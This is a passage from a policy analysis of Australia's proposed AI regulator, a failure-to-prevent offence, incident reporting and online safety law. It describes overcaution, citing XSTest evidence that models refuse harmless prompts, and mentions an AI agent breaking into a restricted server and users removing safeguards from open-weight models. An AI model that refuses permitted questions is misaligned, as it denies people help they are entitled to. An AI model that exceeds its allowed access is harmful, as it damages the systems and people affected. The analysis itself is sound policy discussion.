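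The software firm in the example might also be liable. As quoted, the review refers to a company "responsible for developing an AI model", without limiting this to frontier AI. A firm that gives an existing model further training has arguably developed a new one. The offence could then cover start-ups and ordinary software companies, which the six obligations don't. If the government means to cover only frontier companies, its loose definition of frontier AI matters even more here than it does for the six obligations, because a competitor's release of a better model could change whether a company is exposed to criminal liability.

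The review's phrase could also cover deliberate misuse, although it fits an agent that acts without instructions better than one that does as a criminal asks. If a fraudster tells a chatbot to write convincing emails that appear to come from a bank, it is natural to say that the fraudster engaged in harmful conduct and used the model to do it. A company that had to prevent such misuse might restrict or monitor its customers more closely.

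Open-weight models are the hardest case, because the developer cannot fix or recall the copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. The developer can take reasonable steps only before release, by testing the model, checking how easily the safeguards can be removed, and deciding whether to publish it at all. Since it is foreseeable that somebody will remove the safeguards, a strict court might treat publication itself as the failure. Parliament could avoid this by holding developers responsible only for the version they released, and whoever modified it responsible for the modified version. But unless the law also required developers to test how easily the safeguards can be removed, a developer could publish a dangerous model with weak safeguards and blame whoever removed them.

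### Prosecuting a foreign company

The existing computer offences can apply to conduct wholly outside Australia if the result occurs within the country, so the agent's entry into an Australian server could have given Australian courts jurisdiction. A prosecutor would have needed the Attorney-General's written consent to charge a foreign company over conduct wholly abroad.

A failure-to-prevent offence may be hard to apply to foreign companies if, as claimed, it is a world first. Under the Criminal Code's usual rules, a defendant who acted wholly in a foreign country has a defence if that country has no corresponding offence. The United States has laws against hacking, so this defence would not have helped OpenAI much in a case about unauthorised access. But a company that built and tested its model in California could argue that failing to prevent harm by a model is not a crime there. Parliament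 can rule out this defence by applying the Code's widest category of jurisdiction, but it would have to do so explicitly.

Having jurisdiction over an American company would not by itself get Australia the company's documents or money. Australian investigators could request evidence through the mutual assistance treaty with the United States, but that process is slow. Australia could seek the extradition of an executive but not of a company, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' criminal fines. In practice, Australia would rely on the company's assets in Australia and its wish to keep doing business there.

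This can take years, as it did in an earlier civil case. In 2020 the Australian privacy regulator sued Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained users' data. The American parent company argued that it did not carry on business in Australia, and the courts did not dispose of that argument until 2023. The case ended in December 2024 with a $50 million settlement. A bill could save some of that time by requiring frontier companies to appoint a representative in Australia who can receive legal notices and must keep certain records.

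### Civil penalties and criminal charges

Santow told Dynamic Business that the civil regime would be "much more useful" than the criminal offences. He compared it with workplace safety law, in which he said unreasonable conduct attracts a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. He is probably right, because a regulator seeking a civil penalty has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, and can bring it over a missed deadline or an inadequate security control before anyone gets hurt.

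The comparison needs a small correction, because even the less serious breaches of a safety duty are crimes under the model workplace safety law, which most Australian states have adopted. These breaches are usually punishable only by fines, but recklessness or gross negligence makes the offence more serious. The law also requires a company's officers to exercise due diligence themselves, which is close to what Walsh wants. Australia therefore has long experience of criminal offences based on unreasonable risk, and factories have been able to operate under them.

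The same conduct could easily breach both the civil and the criminal provisions. If a company ignored repeated warnings about an AI agent and the agent then broke into a bank's computer systems, the regulator could seek a civil penalty for poor security controls while prosecutors charged the company with failing to prevent the harm. The federal government's standard rules for civil penalties would deal with much of this overlap if the bill adopts them. Under those rules, a court puts the civil case on hold during a prosecution for substantially the same conduct, and cannot impose a civil penalty after a conviction.

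Incident reports are harder to reconcile with criminal offences. Companies in Australia have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a mandatory report could become evidence against the company that files it. The review also proposes protecting companies that disclose incidents, and a bill will have to specify whether that protection extends to criminal trials. Without it, a company that discovers a breach will have its lawyers review every sentence before it tells anyone, but if the protection is too broad, companies could avoid prosecution by reporting early.

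A trial would also need people who can explain why a model behaved as it did. In November, the Australian Computer Society, the professional body for technology workers, asked the government to set clear capability requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents. Those requirements matter even more in a criminal case, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the company's own engineers may be the best-informed witnesses.

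Severe penalties can also discourage investment. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) described the government as "walking a tightrope" between that risk and the need to punish poor safety. Civil penalties probably make it easier to balance the two, since the regulator can match them to the breach without branding the company a criminal.

### How drafting could answer the vagueness objection

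Ministers have defended the criminal proposals mainly by saying the law is behind the technology. Burke said criminal law had to be up to date "for how this new technology is able to act". Albanese said law needed to get ahead of a fast-changing world and in some cases catch up with it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the current offences are enough, because those offences were written for cases where a person knows what is happening. It does not answer Harper's complaint, made on Reclaim The Net, that the new terms are undefined. That complaint becomes more pressing when technology changes fast, because rapid change is a reason to word offences broadly.

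"Harmful conduct" is the term that most needs a definition. The bribery law could serve as a model, since it applies to conduct that would be an offence under Australian rules even when it happens abroad. An AI law could similarly define conduct as harmful if a person who did the same thing, with the necessary intention and knowledge, would be committing one of a list of serious crimes. The list might include computer intrusion, serious damage to infrastructure and helping to make biological weapons, but would exclude offensive remarks and bad stock tips. The June breach would qualify if the files were restricted, and the case would then depend on what OpenAI had done to prevent it.

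"Reasonable steps" is less troubling than critics suggest. Courts apply standards of reasonableness all the time, and the model workplace safety law shows how a statute can guide them. It tells them to weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it could be, what the company knew or should have known, what precautions were available, and whether their cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. An AI bill could use much the same list and add matters specific to the technology, such as:

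- whether the model had open access to the internet;
- whether anyone was monitoring it;
- what earlier tests had shown; and
- how much control the developer still had over the model when the harm occurred.

The bill could also treat compliance with the six obligations as strong evidence that a company acted reasonably. Compliance should not be a complete defence, because a company could then fill in the paperwork and ignore a danger that the rules had not anticipated. Official guidance would help if the government published it well before the offence took effect, which would be possible if the offence began some months after the bill passed. The guidance would need frequent revision, because precautions that were adequate in June 2026 may look negligent two years later. The bill should require courts to judge a company by what was reasonable when it acted.

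## Whether the plan would reach users' speech and private data

Neither the six obligations nor the outline of the criminal offence mentions chatbot users, but both could affect them. A company that fears prosecution might refuse more of their questions, and a company that reports an incident might send the government some of what they typed. Censorship and surveillance could each happen without the other, though Harper, writing on Reclaim The Net, treats them together. A company can refuse a question without disclosing who asked it, or answer every question in a conversation and then pass the conversation to the police.

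### Lawful speech and the six obligations

None of the six obligations mentions lawful content or what a chatbot may say. The duty to identify and manage serious risks comes closest to covering speech, because the government has not said which risks count as serious.

The overseas rules differ on this. The European code of practice requires every signatory to assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation", the use of a model to influence people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. California's law covers only catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in much the same form. If Australia copied the European list, its regulator could ask companies what they do about political persuasion, but it would have little reason to ask under the Californian definition.

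The Australian Constitution gives users limited protection. The High Court has found that it contains an implied freedom of political communication, which can invalidate a law that burdens political speech more than its purpose justifies. Chugg notes that the freedom restrains lawmakers and officials, and ordinarily gives no one a claim against a private company that suppresses lawful material. If OpenAI refused to answer a user's question because of a law, the user might be able to challenge that law but could not sue OpenAI for breaching the freedom.

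### Why a company might refuse too much

Whether the plan would lead to censorship indirectly depends on what a company stands to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives a million questions about mixing household chemicals, ten of them from people who will use the answer to hurt someone. Suppose also that each of those harms would bring a $10 million penalty, and that each refusal loses the company $1 in business.

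Refusing all one million questions would cost the company $1 million, even though 999,990 of the people asking mean no harm. The company could instead spend $200,000 on a filter that stops nine of the ten dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 10,000 harmless ones. Including lost business, the filter would cost about $210,000, plus whatever the company has to pay for the one dangerous request that gets through.

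| Legal rule in the invented example | Cost of refusing everything | Expected cost of using the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The company is liable for every harm | $1 million | $10.21 million |
| It is liable only if it failed to take reasonable steps, and the filter clearly counts | $1 million | $0.21 million |
| The same rule, but with a 10% chance that a court finds the filter inadequate | $1 million | $1.21 million |

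The proposed failure-to-prevent offence refers to reasonable steps, which should put companies in the second row. But about an 8% chance of losing in court is enough to make refusing everything the cheaper choice again. Vague wording could therefore restrict users even if the courts eventually interpreted it sensibly.

Real companies have more options than the company in the example, such as answering part of a question or leaving out the dangerous quantities. They also lose more than $1 when a customer leaves for a competitor.

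### Evidence from online platforms

Experience with websites supports the general worry. In 2011 the researcher Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven online companies in India, where a company could lose its legal protection by ignoring a valid one. Six removed more than the law required. The sample is tiny, but the test is informative because Dara knew the complaints were defective. Craigslist's closure of its personals section in 2018 is a more drastic example of over-removal.

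Germany's experience is less alarming. A law that applied from 2018 threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to deal with complaints about illegal posts. In the first half of that year, YouTube removed only a little over a quarter of the items reported under the law. This figure does not show how many removals were mistakes, and YouTube may have changed its own rules to be safe. Still, a company that deleted everything people complained about would have removed far more. It probably helped that the fines did not apply to single errors.

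This evidence applies only partly to AI models. A website usually gets a complaint about a particular post, whereas an AI developer has to decide in advance how its model will treat a class of questions, so one cautious decision can affect millions of people. But a user who is refused an answer can rephrase the question or try another model, while someone whose post disappears loses the audience for it.

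AI models can also refuse too many harmless requests even when their developers face no legal threat. In a 2023 test called XSTest, Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a running program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Newer models generally make fewer of these mistakes, but the test shows that fear of bad publicity can be enough to cause them. Nobody has measured how many more refusals criminal liability would cause, since no country is known to have imposed it on developers in this form.

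Companies would probably refuse more questions if Parliament creates the offence, mostly in fields such as chemistry, biology and computer security, where useful and dangerous questions look alike. The evidence does not suggest that they would start refusing to discuss politics. The six obligations would have a smaller effect on refusals if companies are penalised for poor security or late reports, because refusing questions would not help them avoid those penalties.

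### How users' conversations could reach the government

The plan would most likely reach users' speech and private data through incident notification. The June breach involved no customer, so a full report would have contained mainly the researchers' question and a log of what the agent did. But if a customer had told an agent to find a way into the portal, an investigator would want to see the instructions. Logs can also expose people who have never used the product. If the agent had copied patients' records from a hospital, for example, a complete log might have contained them.

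According to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), a government consultation paper in September proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting. A duty limited to training would seldom involve customers' conversations, but the duty ministers described in November is not limited to training.

The other obligations pose smaller risks:

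- Security controls could lead a company to monitor its customers' use of agents more closely. The company would hold more data about them, which the government could later seek, but the obligation does not itself require the company to send anything.
- Risk management and published safety frameworks need statistics and descriptions of dangers. A company might include a real conversation as an illustration, but it could as easily make one up.
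- Independent evaluators can normally write their own test questions. They would need real conversations only to check something like whether a company's monitoring catches misuse, and the company could remove names first.
- Updated rules could expand what an incident report must contain after Parliament has passed the law.

The regulator could also reach users' data through investigation powers, which are not on the government's list. Regulators usually have such powers, and a regulator looking into a poor incident report could demand the records behind it. The government has not said what investigation powers the AI regulator would have, but they could matter more for privacy than the obligations.

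Australian police can already get private conversations. Under an agreement with the United States that took effect in January 2024, they can serve orders on American technology companies when investigating serious crimes, if an independent authority approves. The danger in the AI bill is that officials could receive conversations attached to a safety report without anyone having approved a search.

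### What the Cyber Security Act 2024 protects

Parliament has already had to decide what the government may do with sensitive information that companies must report to it. Since the end of May 2025, businesses that pay a ransom to hackers have had to tell the government within 72 hours. The duty covers businesses with annual turnover of at least $3 million and many operators of critical infrastructure, and the reports go to the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Signals Directorate, according to Protiviti (2026), a consultancy.

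The reporting period starts when the business makes the payment or learns that someone has made it on its behalf. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires the report to cover the incident and its effects, the demand, the payment, and communications with the extortionist. The business has to include only what it knows or can find out by reasonable search. An AI law could use the same rule to get early notice without making a company collect every log first.

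The Act then limits how officials can use the report. They may use it to help the business, respond to the incident, brief ministers and carry out a few other listed functions, but not to enforce most civil laws against the business. They may also use it to investigate the business for a crime, though prosecutors generally cannot use the reported information in court as evidence against the business. Investigators could follow a lead from the report but would have to prove their case with other evidence.

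Most of these protections are for the business that files the report. The rule on evidence applies only to proceedings against that business, so it would not help a customer whose messages appeared in the report. The permitted uses also include the functions of intelligence agencies, which the Act defines to include the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic spy agency, and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, which gathers intelligence on organised crime. The Privacy Act still restricts what the departments receiving the reports can do with personal information, but it has its own exceptions for law enforcement.

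The Act has a separate scheme for companies that volunteer information about a cyber incident. It allows that information to be used for a wider range of purposes, including the functions of enforcement bodies such as the Australian Federal Police. The Rapid Review suggests similar protections for reports of AI incidents. If the government copied the existing rules unchanged, a company could report an incident with some confidence, but its customers could be much less confident about how their information would be used.

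The sensitivity of the information is also different. A ransom report mostly concerns a business and a criminal. A chatbot conversation may include someone's illness, marriage or politics, and the person who typed it may have done nothing wrong. The AI bill would therefore need some safeguards that the Cyber Security Act lacks:

- Incident notices should leave out users' conversations unless officials cannot understand the incident without them, and should then leave out names.
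- An official who wants to identify a user or read more of the conversation should need a warrant or a similar order.
- The regulator should be able to use a conversation only to deal with the incident, with a narrow exception for an imminent threat to someone's life.
- It should delete conversations after a fixed period and publish how many notices contained them.

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026), Healey, an American specialist in cyber policy, argues for tying reporting requirements to public policy purposes. That would be a good rule here. If the purpose is to warn other organisations about a fault in a model, the government needs to know what the model did and how to stop it, but seldom who was talking to the model.

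### The arrest in Florida

Harper supports the surveillance argument with a case from the United States. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a 30-year-old woman over messages to Anthropic's Claude. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a local outlet's account of the arrest report. The woman allegedly wrote on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and allegedly said the next day that she had a new gun. An automated monitoring system flagged the messages, and Anthropic's human reviewers judged them serious enough to report to the police. Prosecutors can seek up to 15 years in prison for making written threats of violence. The sheriff said the woman had described using Claude like a "diary".

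The woman was arrested, but the allegations against her are unproven. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) noted on 5 October that Anthropic had not confirmed the case, so the details of Anthropic's role come from the arrest report. Anthropic's staff, not the chatbot, decided to call the police.

No Australian law played a part in this. Anthropic's policy is to give governments information only through valid legal process, except in emergencies when disclosure might prevent imminent physical harm or death. The company appears to have used that exception. Australian privacy law has a similar exception, so a company could already make the same decision about an Australian user, whatever happens to the AI bill.

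The case does show that AI companies have systems for finding worrying conversations and staff who read them. Such cases may not be rare, since Tom's Hardware called this at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, according to the headline linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). A legal duty could lead companies to use these systems more often. The duty to notify incidents would not have this effect as long as it covers only faults in models, because a user's threat is not a fault in the model. A failure-to-prevent offence that covered deliberate misuse would be more worrying, since a company could show that it had taken reasonable steps by watching its users and reporting them early.

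The case is weaker as an example of censorship. Threats to shoot people are a crime in most countries, including Australia, and Claude's users did not lose access to any lawful information. But Chugg's essay suggests an indirect connection by comparing the Digital Duty of Care to a prison where inmates behave because they might be watched at any moment. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary and then hears about the Florida arrest might stop writing about violent thoughts, even to ask for help. The same monitoring might also prevent a shooting, so the sensible question is how serious a threat must be before a company calls the police.

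### The eSafety Commissioner's testimony

Harper's other example is testimony by the eSafety Commissioner that companies do not censor too much. This relies on Harper's account, so the exact words and context are uncertain. Even if the summary is fair, the commissioner is not an ideal witness, because the office takes complaints mainly from people who want harmful material removed. It therefore sees what platforms have left up much more often than lawful posts they have wrongly deleted.

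The commissioner's record is mixed. In March 2024 the office ordered the social network X to remove a Canadian activist's post that attacked a transgender Australian man. X blocked the post in Australia, and both X and the activist challenged the order. A tribunal overturned it in July 2025, after Australians had been unable to see the post for about 15 months. The error was more the regulator's than the company's, but it shows that the system can suppress lawful speech.

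In another case, X resisted the commissioner. After a knife attack on a bishop in a Sydney church in April 2024, the commissioner tried to make X hide videos of the attack from users worldwide, but X agreed to block them only in Australia. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order against X in May, and the commissioner dropped the case in June. A rich company with a strong view will sometimes fight a regulator, but a small one probably can't afford to.

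The testimony is weak evidence either way about the AI plan, because it concerns how platforms treat posts and the commissioner would not run the AI regulator. It is relevant to the Digital Duty of Care, which the commissioner will enforce.

### The Digital Duty of Care

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November 2026, fifteen days after the government announced its plan for an AI regulator. The Senate voted 36 to 23 for it after a deal with the Greens, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law sets minimum safety standards for social media, games, apps and AI chatbots.

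Services will have to look for risks of serious harm and reduce them before anyone gets hurt. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) lists requirements for annual written risk assessments and stronger protection for under-18s from pornography and material on suicide and eating disorders. Users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds and will have to prove their age to see pornography.

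The Greens had the maximum fine raised from $109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue and secured a right for users to sue companies directly. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) suggests that companies could face many lawsuits. The right to sue may make companies more cautious than the fines do, because if the regulator chooses not to pursue a borderline case, any of thousands of potential plaintiffs could still sue.

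The objections closely resemble Harper's to the AI plan. The American ambassador, David Brat, said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. He also complained about the cost to American companies, which suggests that free speech was not his only concern. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the Liberals win the 2028 election. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, complained of "undefined concepts of harm". Chugg adds that small services may close their comment sections or leave Australia because the risk is too great for them. Information Age links to the opposite criticism from the Australia Institute, a think tank, that the duty did not go far enough.

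The government replied that the law is about systems, not what people say. But platforms use those systems to remove posts and to control how many people see the rest, so a duty to change the systems can affect lawful speech even if it doesn't mention speech. The government's reply is true in the sense that no official has to approve or reject each post. Some of the duties also hardly affect speech, such as letting people turn off a recommendation algorithm, which gives them more control over what they see.

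The reply is weakest for chatbots. On a social network, one can distinguish a post from the system that distributes it, but a chatbot's system writes the words, so a rule about how the system handles self-harm is also a rule about what the chatbot may say about it. That may be a good rule, especially for children, but the government would do better to defend it on those grounds.

The government has encouraged people to confuse the planned regulator with the Digital Duty of Care by putting the duty on its July list of AI safety priorities. Fears about users' speech and private data apply to the two measures to different extents.

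| Fear | Digital Duty of Care | AI regulator and proposed offence |
|---|---|---|
| A platform removes lawful posts | Real risk, with fines and private lawsuits behind it | None of the obligations covers posts |
| A chatbot refuses lawful questions | Likely on subjects such as self-harm, particularly for young users | Possible, mainly because of the proposed offence |
| Adults have to prove their age | Yes, to see pornography | No |
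| Companies monitor users more | Likely, since they must look for risks | Possible where customers direct agents |
| Officials receive users' conversations | Possible during an investigation | Possible in incident notices and investigations |

### Whether the two regulators could work together

Some incidents would interest both the eSafety Commissioner and the AI regulator. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to stop eating, the Commissioner could ask whether the company had protected the teenager. The AI regulator might treat the same conversation as misaligned behaviour, because the company had trained the model not to do that. The company could end up sending the conversation to both agencies under laws with different privacy rules.

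The government has said the regulators will be separate, but not whether they may exchange information. The Online Safety Act already lets the commissioner disclose information to a list of other authorities, including the police. Parliament would probably have to add the AI regulator to that list and write matching rules for disclosures from the AI regulator to the commissioner. Sharing powers would be a bigger step than sharing information. For instance, the AI regulator could not order a platform to remove a post unless Parliament gave it that power.

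The agencies have good reason to share some information, since a company should not have to explain the same fault twice while it is trying to fix it. But one agency could collect a conversation to understand a security problem, and another could then use it to police content. The bill could prevent most of this by letting the AI regulator tell the commissioner about a fault in a model, but requiring a warrant before it hands over the conversations that revealed the fault.
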